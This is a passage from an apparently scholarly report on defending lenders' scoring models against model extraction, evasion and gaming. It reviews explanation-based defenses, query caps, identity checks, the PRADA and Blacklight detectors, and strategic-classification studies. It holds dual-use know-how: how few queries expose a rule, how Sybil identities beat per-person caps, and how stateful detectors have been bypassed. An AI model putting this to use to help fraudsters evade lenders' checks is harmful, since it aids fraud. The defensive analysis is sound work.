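If the lender adds one condition, it should choose time in the job. The refusal letter would then cite an income below $50,000, use of more than half the credit limit, and less than three years in the job.

Choosing several conditions is harder because they overlap. If nearly all of the 60 remaining people have little in savings, adding the savings condition would hardly shrink the group, and renting might be a better second choice. Zhong and colleagues show that this is a maximum coverage problem, a standard problem that can take very long to solve exactly when there are many conditions. A quick method repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining people. It always excludes at least 63% as many people as the best possible combination, and in the tests it usually took under 0.1 seconds, while an exact search usually took a few seconds.

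Before running the search, the lender checks whether an explanation it has already given fits the new applicant. If so, it repeats that explanation. An attacker who submits many similar applications therefore keeps getting the same explanation.

The attacker can still expose a false lead by testing it. If the usual applicant claims five years in the job, the lender refuses again, perhaps giving the same income and credit-use conditions with "three years or more in the job". By comparing the two letters, the attacker learns that time in the job made no difference. The extra condition forces the attacker to submit one more application, which fits Zhong and colleagues' stated aim of slowing attackers down, not stopping them.

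### Tests on three credit datasets

Zhong and colleagues trained a decision set on each of three credit datasets and let a simulated attacker send it 2,000 queries. The attacker knew how common each value of each entry was, but not which values tended to occur together. They tried three ways of choosing the next query:

- pick a random application that no earlier explanation covers
- use a learning algorithm to pick an informative application that no earlier explanation covers
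- take an earlier application and move one entry just past a limit in its explanation, for example to $5,001 if the limit was $5,000

The attacker then used the explanations as part of the surrogate. If an application matched any explanation collected so far, the surrogate predicted a refusal. Otherwise, it used a model trained on the replies.

The researchers compared Faithful Defense with showing the rule itself, adding random conditions, giving no explanation and using LIME. With up to three added conditions, Faithful Defense's explanations covered fewer of the refused applicants than the rule or random conditions did, for every dataset and every way of choosing queries. On the FICO and German Credit data, the attacker's copies were also usually less accurate, even after 2,000 queries. In some tests, they were about as inaccurate as copies made without explanations.

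The advantage was less clear on the third dataset, which contains loan applications. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the method helps more with larger datasets. But the result may be mostly noise. The dataset has only 480 applications, and they kept a fifth of them for testing, so one changed prediction moved the error rate by about one percentage point.

| Dataset | Applications | Accuracy of the decision set | Best accuracy of a more complex model | LIME's false positive rate |
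|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10,459 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 19.78% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 15.71% |
| Loan applications | 480 | 84.4% | 83.3% | 3.33% |

The last column shows how often LIME's explanations were wrong. On the FICO data, nearly a fifth of the people the model would approve fitted a set of conditions that LIME had given to explain a refusal. For Faithful Defense, the figure is always zero, because everyone who fits its explanation also fits the rule.

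True explanations can also help the attacker, who can rely on all of them when building the copy, whereas some of LIME's are misleading. When the attacker chose queries by changing one entry at a time, Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model as well as LIME or better for the first 1,000 queries, then slightly worse. The early queries matter most to a lender that explains only refusals of full applications, since few attackers could submit 1,000 applications.

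These tests measured copying rather than evasion, and the method looks much weaker against a dishonest borrower. By definition, the explanation contains the whole real rule, including its cut-offs. The usual applicant's letter mentions the $50,000 income cut-off, so a borrower can claim that income and get approved on the second application. Faithful Defense reveals less than showing the full rule, but more than an ordinary US refusal letter, which can leave out the figure.

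### Is a padded reason a true one?

Zhong and colleagues defend the extra condition by pointing out that the lender could split its rule in two. The rule "income under $5,000" could become one rule for people with that income aged 20 or under and another for those over 20. The new model would make the same decision about everyone, and "income under $5,000 and age 20 or under" would be one of its actual rules. Because the lender could have built the model this way from the start, Zhong and colleagues do not consider it unfaithful to explain the model this way.

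They also argue that the alternative may be worse. A company that can't keep an interpretable model secret might switch to a black box and explain its decisions with a method like LIME, which was wrong about many people in their tests.

The splitting argument shows that the explanation is accurate, but an accurate statement can still be a bad explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that most theories of explanation allow for claims that are true and well supported but explain nothing of interest. A well-known example is a teaspoon of salt that someone has "hexed" by waving a hand over it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the hex and the water guarantee that this salt will dissolve, but the hex is irrelevant to why it dissolves. The applicant's age plays the same role in the $5,000 example as the hex does here.

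Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) set a stricter standard in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. A good explanation must guarantee the decision, and must no longer guarantee it if any condition is removed. They worry that an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Splitting the rule doesn't help a lender meet this standard, because income under $5,000 still guarantees a refusal by itself.

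Izza and colleagues also found unnecessary conditions in nearly all the decision trees they examined, including trees that other researchers had made as small as possible. A lender that copies its reasons from a tree may therefore be giving applicants unnecessary conditions by accident. It could easily remove them with Izza and colleagues' algorithms, which take negligible time.

The extra conditions can harm honest applicants. A typical applicant might read "less than three years in the job", wait a year and apply again, then get another refusal and another hard search on their credit file. The note about other possible reasons doesn't prevent this mistake, because it covers only reasons missing from the list, and the mistake comes from the extra conditions on it.

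Zhong and colleagues list several things applicants can do with these explanations, including correcting wrong data, appealing against faulty logic and improving their situation. Applicants can still correct data, because the conditions are true only if the lender's data about them is right. The other two are harder when applicants don't know which conditions mattered. They write in the appendix that the method isn't meant to tell people what to change and is designed to hide which entries the model uses.

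The appendix also argues that US law doesn't require lenders to say what would have led to approval. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a padded reason is acceptable. If the model didn't use age, a letter that gives age as a reason appears to fail Regulation B's accuracy requirement. US law also restricts how lenders use age, so the letter could lead to a discrimination complaint about a factor the model didn't use.

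A lender that had actually split its rule could say that the model checked the applicant's age. A regulator could reply, more convincingly, that age wasn't a principal reason, since the other rule would have refused an older applicant too. In the EU, conditions added to hide which data mattered would be hard to defend after the Court of Justice's ruling on the Austrian phone contract.

The applicant also has to trust the lender's choice of conditions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that without a duty to disclose, companies decide for themselves what to reveal, so people shouldn't take claims about technical opacity at face value. It adds that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, as Zhong and colleagues also found on their credit data. A lender that can choose what to reveal could hide an embarrassing reason among harmless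 ones.

Where the law allows it, a lender could avoid most of these problems by naming the factors that mattered but not the cut-offs. Zhong and colleagues would consider this explanation incomplete because it doesn't show how the model combined the factors. But it wouldn't mislead the applicant, and it would keep the $50,000 figure from a dishonest borrower.

### Counterfactuals with noise built in

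Another approach makes counterfactual explanations less informative by adding noise to the program that writes them. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, did this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, a method M must satisfy:

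Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S is any set of possible results. Smaller ε and δ give stronger protection. The researchers applied this to a neural network that generates counterfactuals. At each training step, they limited how much a single record could change the network and then added random noise.

The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the training data and sent random inputs. On the Give Me Some Credit data, with 50 to 200 queries, copies made from ordinary counterfactuals agreed with the original model 83% to 87% of the time. With private counterfactuals, agreement fell to between 60% and 75%, close to the level reached without any counterfactuals. On a housing dataset, copies made from private counterfactuals were often worse than copies made without any.

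The private counterfactuals were also less useful as advice. On the same credit data, following one raised the score for the desired outcome by an average of 0.121, compared with 0.243 for an ordinary counterfactual. A rise of 0.121 would take the example lender's usual applicant from 0.119 to 0.24, well short of approval. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured this on random inputs, so the loss for real applicants could be larger or smaller.

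Differential privacy guarantees protection for training records, but Ezzeddine and colleagues tested it only against model copying and left attacks on training records for later work. As Oksuz and colleagues point out, attackers can still copy a differentially private model. If the example lender trained its formula with differential privacy, the weight on income might come out as 0.48 instead of 0.5, and an attacker with four exact scores would calculate 0.48.

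### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tried to stop feature-importance explanations from revealing who was in the training data. They limited extreme values (clipping), set small ones to zero (masking) and added random noise. Applied to the example lender's importance numbers for the usual applicant, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Income | Credit use | Years in job |
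|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | +2.0 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Clip to between −2 and +2 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Set values smaller than 0.5 to zero | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Add noise | +1.9 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Clipping hides unusually large values, which can be a sign that the model trained on that record. Masking removes small but consistent differences between training records and others, and noise makes any remaining differences harder to detect.

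Across 15 explanation methods and three sets of photographs, Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced this leakage by 46.5% to 95%. They used the three steps only on methods without adjustable settings. For SHAP and LIME, they changed settings such as the number of pieces the software cuts an image into. On one dataset, changing SHAP's settings reduced the share of training images that an attack identified from 5.04% to zero, when the attack was allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of other images. A loan form has no image to cut up, so a lender can't assume it would get the same result.

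The reported average loss of usefulness is at most 3.3%. Usefulness is measured by how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, which captures stability but not correctness. For example, an explanation that always showed zero for every entry would be perfectly stable but useless to the applicant.

Protecting training records does little for the person whose explanation leaks, and that person may never have been in the training data. Someone who knows the weight on income and sees the altered "+1.9" on a stranger's report would still estimate an income of $38,000, close to the true $40,000.

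Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense against copying but not against attacks on training records. Anchors, one of the methods in the DeepLeak tests, also explains a decision with a set of conditions, and it was among the leakiest. In one dataset, the attack identified 45.44% of the training images before the researchers changed Anchors' settings and 14.16% afterwards. Anchors chooses its conditions differently, so this result doesn't apply directly to Faithful Defense. But Faithful Defense chooses conditions by counting people in the lender's own data, so a lender should check what the chosen conditions reveal about those people.

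### A small distortion that barely helped

Making an explanation look different may not stop an attack. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* describes an attack that generates its own images and uses the target model's explanations to train a copy of that model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, slightly distorting those explanations changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 points on a general set of photographs.

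The distorted explanations probably still showed roughly which parts of each image mattered, and the attacker also had the model's undistorted predictions. A lender that slightly distorted its SHAP values but kept showing exact scores would have the same problem.

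## Limiting and linking queries

A lender can also limit how many replies each person gets without changing the replies themselves. It might accept only three applications per person, charge a fee, make people wait between attempts, or verify their identity before showing them a score. It can also search its records for groups of applications that seem to come from a single attacker. All of these controls depend on linking, which means recognising that several queries came from the same person or group. If an attacker applies under ten identities and the lender fails to link them, a cap of three per person still allows thirty applications.

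### What a cap of three would do

If the example lender accepts three applications per identity, an attacker needs a new identity for every three replies. Copying the whole decision rule also takes at least two credit files, because the attacker has to see what happens when the share of the credit limit in use changes, and that figure comes from the credit bureau.

| What the lender shows | Replies needed to copy the rule | Identities needed |
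|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 2 | 2 |
| The income that would have been enough | 3 | 2 |
| Exact score | 4 | 2 |
| Approve or decline | About 30 | About 10 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10% | 33 | 11 |

The cap makes no difference to the first three attacks, since the attacker needed two identities anyway. It matters more when the lender shows only decisions or coarse scores. Ten identities may be too few for the yes-or-no attack, because each stolen identity has its own credit file, and a halving search works best when the other entries stay the same.

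The cap does even less to stop a borrower who wants one false application approved. With exact scores, the third application succeeds, so the borrower never reaches the limit. With decisions alone, the lender might refuse a claimed income of $40,000, then approve $140,000 and $90,000. The cap ends the search there, and the borrower has to back up a claim of $90,000 instead of the $83,750 they would have found with six replies.

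Caps work much better for complicated models. Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 108,200 queries to copy a neural network from its decisions, which would take about 36,000 identities at three queries each. But if the lender sends detailed explanations, each reply is more informative, so the attacker needs fewer replies and the cap protects the model much less. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues conclude that firms can't rely on limiting volume alone. They rate the evidence that query budgets stop explanation-based attacks as only partial or indirect.

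### Fees, waiting times and shared devices

A rough estimate of what an attack costs is:

(replies × cost per application) + (identities × cost per identity)

Suppose each application costs $20 and a usable identity costs $150 (both figures are invented). Copying the example lender's rule then costs $380 if the lender shows exact scores and $2,100 if it shows only decisions. Either amount would be small for a fraudster who plans to take a $10,000 loan and never repay it. A group that used the $2,100 copy to get 50 loans would spend $42 per loan on copying. Copying the neural network would cost about $7.6 million.

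Every honest applicant would also have to pay the $20 fee. This would be especially hard on people who are short of money and unsure whether they qualify. Free eligibility checks help these people more than most.

A waiting period does not delay someone who applies once. If the example lender required 30 days between attempts, a lone borrower would have to wait 60 days to submit a third application. But if the lender shows exact scores, four accomplices can still send one query each on the same day. The wait has no effect on them unless the lender can tell that they are working together.

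A lender that can't be sure who is applying may count devices or payment cards instead of people. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, recommend device fingerprinting, which identifies a computer by details of its hardware and software. This can expose one laptop that sends 30 applications in different names. It can also block honest people who share a library computer, while an attacker with a phone and a laptop counts as two people. Requiring a payment card has similar problems, since couples may share one and some applicants have none.

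### Free checks and score simulators

The services described earlier set very different limits, from FICO's suggested monthly or quarterly updates to MoneySuperMarket's unlimited free checks.

A lender can't enforce a query cap on a comparison site. MoneySuperMarket's checks are soft searches, which other lenders can't see, and a third party calculates the scores. A fraudster could try 20 incomes there and then send the lender one application that looks ordinary. Only the site or its score supplier could notice the other 19 attempts.

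The site could prevent this by limiting how many different incomes a visitor may enter in a month, without limiting visits or other changes. Someone who mistyped a salary or got a pay rise would rarely need to enter more than two or three. A visitor could still come back every week to see whether paying off a card had helped, because the new balance would come from the credit bureau.

A score simulator is harder to control. It shows customers how their score might change if, for example, they paid off a card or missed a payment. Every query is openly hypothetical, so the lender has no false statement to catch. If the example lender offered a simulator with a slider for each entry and showed exact scores, an attacker could collect the four replies in under a minute. The attacker wouldn't need a second credit file, because they could change the credit use in the simulator.

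The lender could offer a few preset changes instead, such as "pay off half of this card", and reply with a range. A customer choosing between paying off a card and saving the money would still get a useful answer. An attacker would need more replies, and each would apply to one real credit file.

### False and borrowed identities

An attacker can get around a per-person cap by using several identities. Some may belong to accomplices who apply in their own names, and some to victims of identity theft. Others may be synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details, such as a genuine Social Security number and a made-up name. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for an attack that uses many accounts controlled by one person.

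Attempts to pass as someone else are common where there is money to collect. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) reports that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The figure covers only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how many succeeded. The man in the wigs, mentioned earlier, filed at least 180 false claims. With a cap of three replies per identity, 180 identities would get 540 replies, 18 times as many as an attacker needs to copy the example lender's rule from its decisions.

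Checking identity before showing a score makes each extra identity harder to obtain. NIST's identity guidelines, written for federal agencies and the services that verify people online, set three levels of identity checks. The lowest requires the service to confirm the applicant's core details, such as name and date of birth, with a reliable source. NIST designed this level to limit automated mass enrolment and protect against synthetic identities. The middle level requires more evidence and stronger proof that it belongs to the applicant. The highest requires the applicant to meet in person with a trained agent, who collects a biometric such as a fingerprint.

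At every level, the service must check that the applicant isn't recorded as dead. NIST also recommends several checks that could help link queries or expose false identities:

- whether the phone number has recently moved to a new user or device
- how long the phone or email account has existed
- whether the mailing address is a virtual post office box
- whether transactions are arriving unusually often or in an unusual pattern

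An accomplice who applies with a real name, an old phone number and a normal address would pass all of these checks, while an honest person who has just moved and changed phones might fail some. NIST acknowledges that how well fraud checks work depends on the applicants as well as the technology. It requires services to give people who fail a way to resolve the problem, and recommends offering a trained person's help to those who fail an automated remote check.

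Even the lowest level may be more trouble than many visitors to a free eligibility page will accept. A lender could show everyone a broad range and give the more precise score only to people who complete an identity check. An attacker would then need a verified identity to get precise scores.

### What a failed identity check reveals

An identity check can leak information the same way a credit decision can. Suppose a fraudster has a stolen name and Social Security number but isn't sure of the date of birth. If the page shows "date of birth doesn't match", the fraudster learns that the other details were probably right and can try another date. NIST calls this practice of cleaning up stolen data "data washing".

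Its guidelines require identity services to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of the details they entered were correct, but let each service choose how. The simplest method is to show the same general message, such as "we couldn't verify your identity", whichever detail was wrong. A fraudster can still tell whether an attempt succeeded, so the service also needs to limit attempts. An honest applicant who mistyped one digit gets the same unhelpful message and may have to call someone for help.

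By contrast, US credit law requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons under Regulation B, even when it suspects fraud. Regulation B and the rules for identity checks cover different steps, so a lender could keep its identity check uninformative and still give reasons for its credit decisions. The division is less clear when the lender refuses an application because the identity check failed.

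### Looking at the distances between queries

If an attacker has enough identities, the lender can try to recognise the attack from the applications themselves. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier query that came from the same customer and got the same decision.

An ordinary customer's queries vary naturally, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between them to form roughly a bell curve. Programs that copy models often generate each query by changing an earlier one by a set amount, which produces a spike at certain distances. PRADA uses the standard Shapiro-Wilk statistical test to score how closely the distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

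On a model that reads handwritten digits, the detector caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognises traffic signs, it missed one of four attacks at the setting that produced no false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, it caught all four but raised false alarms in 0.1% of batches of 50 ordinary queries.

That 0.1% leaves out one group of simulated customers, who sent series of 30 pictures of the same sign, as a car might while driving towards it. Their pictures were close together within a series and far apart between series, so the distances didn't form a bell curve. At the more sensitive setting, these customers set off many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may therefore not be reliable everywhere.

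*PRADA* also estimates that an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked would need at least 3 to 10 times as many extra queries as the attack itself used to defeat it, depending on the attack. This would be a serious expense if each query required a full loan application, but would matter much less on a free page. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that PRADA's assumption about how attackers choose their queries suits one family of attacks but not the newer methods of copying models.

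A more basic problem for a lender is that PRADA starts only after a customer has sent 100 queries. The attacks on the example lender need only four exact scores or about 30 decisions.

Pooling everyone's applications would provide enough data, but PRADA examines each customer separately. According to *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), no detector of model copying at the time combined queries from different users, so all were vulnerable to attackers with several accounts.

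### Fingerprints of similar queries

Another group of detectors is designed to stop evasion. An attacker who adjusts an input until the model accepts it sends many similar queries, and a system that stores earlier queries can detect the similarity. Researchers call such a system stateful. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed an early version, which compared each image with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account if they were too similar, though the attacker could continue from another account.

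*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector designed for attackers with many accounts. It turns each image into a fingerprint, a set of short codes calculated from different parts of the image. Changing a few pixels alters only some of the codes, so two versions of the same picture still share most of them. The detector compares each new fingerprint with those from all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. If too many codes match, it refuses to answer the query.

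In tests on images, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, although they needed thousands to succeed. It took nearly 40 queries on average to detect one method, the Boundary Attack, because that attack starts from a different picture. When Blacklight refused every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded. Against the 2019 detector, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

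Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later adapted existing attacks to four stateful detectors, including Blacklight, and raised the best attack success rates from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). Blacklight's developers, Li and colleagues, had already tried several countermeasures against it without defeating it, so a detector that passes its developers' tests may still fail someone else's.

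*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* describes how a shared record of queries also creates a privacy risk. If a lender's page refuses any application that closely resembles an earlier one, a curious person could enter a neighbour's details and learn from the refusal that the neighbour had applied. The lender could avoid this by handling such applications quietly instead of rejecting them immediately.

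Blacklight is meant to clear its records every day or two. That is long enough to catch an attack on images, which needs thousands of similar queries. To catch an attack that needs only four queries, a lender would have to keep fingerprints for months, which increases both the privacy risk and the number of honest applications that match by chance.

### What NIST advises about query limits

NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning lists limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as ways to hinder model copying. It warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around these defenses and that firms should use them "with caution". The guide also notes that recent evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit that seems strict to an ordinary cloud customer may still allow an attack.

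NIST is also working on more practical advice. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline from January, includes software that screens job applicants as one of its two examples. The outline calls for automated monitoring that detects attempts to extract information about the model and alerts the right staff. It also lists output filtering among the controls it may add. It doesn't specify how many applications per person would be suspicious.

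NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June). When the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on October 20, 2026, it still had only the January outline. Employers and lenders therefore have official support for monitoring queries but no official number for a cap.

### Honest people who apply twice

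Juuti and colleagues intended PRADA to work with any type of data, while Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for images. Both groups tested their detectors only on images. Feng and colleagues tested four detectors, one of which was for malicious software. None of these results shows how a detector would perform on loan or job applications.

Blacklight assumes that honest people rarely send nearly identical queries. That is reasonable for photographs, which contain thousands of numbers or more, but much less reasonable for a short form. Suppose the example lender treats two applications as similar when they match on income to the nearest $5,000, credit use to the nearest tenth, and years in the job. With about 20 common incomes, 10 levels of credit use and 20 values for years in the job, there are 4,000 combinations. Among 1,000 applicants spread evenly over them, about 125 pairs would match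 by chance. Real applicants cluster around typical values, so more pairs would match.

A longer form would reduce these coincidences, but it wouldn't help with people who apply again, perhaps to correct a typing mistake, add overtime pay, or report that they have paid off part of a card. MoneySuperMarket and JobLink encourage this. The applications are nearly identical and change in the direction that raises the score, so they look much like a hill-climbing attack. Oksuz and colleagues note that copying a model through counterfactual explanations can also resemble honest use, because it takes few queries.

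Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In a test on pictures of clothing, *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) found that the lowest threshold flagged everyone, including ordinary users, while the highest missed all three attacks. Several thresholds in between correctly separated attackers from ordinary users, but they might not do so for applicants whose honest behaviour looks more like an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of stateful detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

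False alarms matter more because attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people use an eligibility page and 20 of them are attackers. A detector that flags 90% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else would flag 18 attackers and 499 honest people. If the lender blocked all 517, more than 96% of the people it blocked would be honest. Reviewing each case for 15 minutes instead would take about 129 hours.

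A cloud company can refuse a suspicious query with little harm to an honest customer, who can usually send another picture. But a lender that rejected anyone who set off an alarm could deny someone a loan for correcting a mistake. It would do less harm to hide the exact score from flagged visitors for a while, or to ask for proof of the entry that keeps changing. An honest applicant who got a pay rise can produce a payslip, while a fraudster who has tried six incomes would have to forge one.

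## How applicants respond to disclosure and secrecy

Applicants respond to a lender's rule even when the lender hides it. They guess the rule from friends' tips, websites and their own earlier refusals, then adjust what they submit. Secrecy therefore improves a lender's decisions only if these guesses do less damage than accurate knowledge would. In simulations with real loan data, secrecy made a carefully designed rule less accurate, but in a field experiment in Kenya, hidden rules produced smaller errors than published ones.

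### When a lie is worth its cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game in which a firm publishes its rule, then each applicant decides whether to change any entries. Approval is worth +1 to the applicant and refusal −1, so turning a refusal into an approval gains 2. The applicant makes the least burdensome change that works, but only if the burden is less than 2. The firm wants to judge people by their original entries, so it needs a rule that still works after applicants have responded to it.

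Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts a child's success, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones.

Suppose a loan from the example lender is worth $1,500 to each applicant. Stated income is cheap to falsify, at $250 in forged documents and risk for each extra $10,000. Years in the job are expensive, at $500 each, because somebody at the employer has to confirm the false dates. The usual applicant ($40,000 income, 0.8 of the credit limit used, two years in the job) then has these options:

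| Entry | Change needed for approval | Cost | Largest lie worth telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | $40,000 more | $1,000 | $60,000, or 3 points of z |
| Years in job | 10 more | $5,000 | 3 years, or 0.6 points of z |

The applicant lies about income and gets the loan. So does almost everyone else whose true z is between −3 and 0.

The lender can respond by raising its cut-off from z = 0 to z = 3. The usual applicant would now need $100,000 of false income, which costs $2,500, and gives up. Someone with a true z of 0.5, who is a good risk, can still get approved by claiming an extra $50,000 of income. The lender's decisions are accurate again, but only if good applicants exaggerate too, because the lender refuses anyone with a true z between 0 and 3 who tells the truth.

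This result is harsher for a lender than for a school. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as behaviour that isn't dishonest, such as buying books, so good applicants need only spend money or effort to meet a higher bar. On a loan form, they may have to lie to meet it.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how hard it would be for spammers to adapt. They hoped such methods would let firms publish their decision rules. They argued that secrecy isn't a robust solution because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from outcomes.

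### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption that a lender which raises its cut-off to allow for gaming can only gain by also keeping its rule secret. In the paper, applicants estimate the hidden rule from other people's results. This also happens in practice, as when members of the public in Germany donated data to a project that tried to work out the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

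They define the price of opacity as:

error rate when applicants respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

If the price is positive, the lender makes fewer mistakes by publishing.

Even a small error in the guess can cause many wrong refusals. Suppose the example lender's secret cut-off is z = 3 and everyone believes it is 2.9. Applicants who exaggerate add just enough income to reach 2.9, so the lender refuses all of them, including good risks with a true z from 0 to 2.9. Guessing too high by the same amount does much less harm. If everyone believes the cut-off is 3.1, most applicants overshoot the real cut-off and get approved, and only those with a true z between 0 and 0.1 wrongly decide that exaggerating isn't worth it.

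Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must hurt the lender if the share of applicants it turns from approved to refused is more than twice the lender's error rate under the published rule. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and secrecy causes 12% of applicants to lose their approval. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be bad risks whom the lender would have approved by mistake. At least 7 are good risks who are now wrongly refused. Secrecy therefore corrects at most 5 points of error and adds at least 7, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

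If secrecy affects fewer people, it can help or hurt. In one simulated population, it consistently reduced errors. It can also help a lender that hasn't allowed for gaming. If the example lender still approves at z = 0, the people who lie to reach that cutoff are bad risks, so the lender benefits when they guess wrong and fall short.

The researchers also ran simulations on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using six entries that borrowers could plausibly change. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points and led to wrongful refusals for about half of the creditworthy applicants. When each had seen 4,096 results, far more than any real borrower would see, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

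The loan data were real, but the applicants' responses were simulated, and applicants counted as creditworthy if Prosper graded them B or better, whether or not they repaid. The simulated lender also did not know what applicants believed about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict applicants' guesses could design its rule around them, but they consider that less realistic.

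### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested published and hidden rules on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that assess them by how they use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

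Each week, the app gave participants a new challenge. In some weeks they had nothing to do, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for changing one thing, such as the number of texts they sent, which showed how easily they could change it. In the last part of the study, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, high earners.

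The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula behind the guess. Both groups learned the target and the reward, but one also got the formula in plain language and sliders they could move to see what different behaviour would earn. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example of a formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

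Some payments used an ordinary prediction rule and others used a rule designed to resist gaming. The table shows the typical error across all targets, which is how far payments were from what people should have received given their real characteristics.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
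| Reward, rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Replacing the hidden ordinary rule with a published resistant one increased error by only 9.3%, but that comparison changes both the rule and whether it is published. With the hidden resistant rule as the baseline, publication would have increased error by about 11%.

Secrecy protected the decisions here, whichever rule the researchers used, partly because people who didn't know the rule often guessed badly. Their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the researchers' estimates, compared with 75.4% for people who had seen the formula. Bad guesses also did less damage than in the Prosper simulations, because payments rose and fell gradually, so nobody lost everything by stopping just short of a cut-off.

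The experiment probably makes secrecy look more durable than it would be for a lender. Participants who had seen the formula for a target never got a hidden challenge for that target afterwards, so they had little chance to build up knowledge. Real fraudsters can take longer. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The report mentions approvals, not scores, so the case resembles the yes-or-no attacks described earlier.

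The stakes were realistic for small phone loans, which averaged about $4.80 in Kenya at the time, but not for a mortgage. Phone use was also a weak predictor of people's characteristics, explaining only about 3% of the differences in income, so a lender with better data has more accuracy to lose.

### Entries that are costly to fake

The resistant rule relies less on behaviour that people can easily change. In the researchers' model, a person's behaviour under a published rule is:

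normal behaviour + (reward per action ÷ cost of changing it)

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of half a cent per action would lead people to send about 14 extra texts a week but make only one extra call. The resistant version of the income rule cut the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls by about an eighth.

People exaggerate to different degrees, so the firm can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th, so a high number of calls might mean a high income or just a talent for gaming.

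A simpler approach is to drop every entry that people can easily fake. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that this made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because even an easily faked entry carries some information. Reducing the entry's weight instead keeps part of that information. The resistant rule's error was still about 2% higher than the ordinary rule's when nobody had a reason to game.

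They also simulated the common practice of retraining an ordinary rule on people's latest behaviour. The retrained rule nearly matched the resistant rule after about four rounds, then got worse.

If the example lender dropped stated income, it would give the same score to two people earning $30,000 and $120,000 whose other entries matched. Checking income would lose less information. Suppose a direct link to payroll records raised the cost of overstating income by $10,000 from $250 to $1,000. The largest lie worth telling would fall from $60,000 to $15,000, or 0.75 points of z, and the lender could set its cut-off at 0.75 instead of 3. Far fewer people would then be refused for telling the truth. But self-employed people without payroll records would probably have a harder time, so the lender would need another way to check their income.

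### Buying a place on someone else's card

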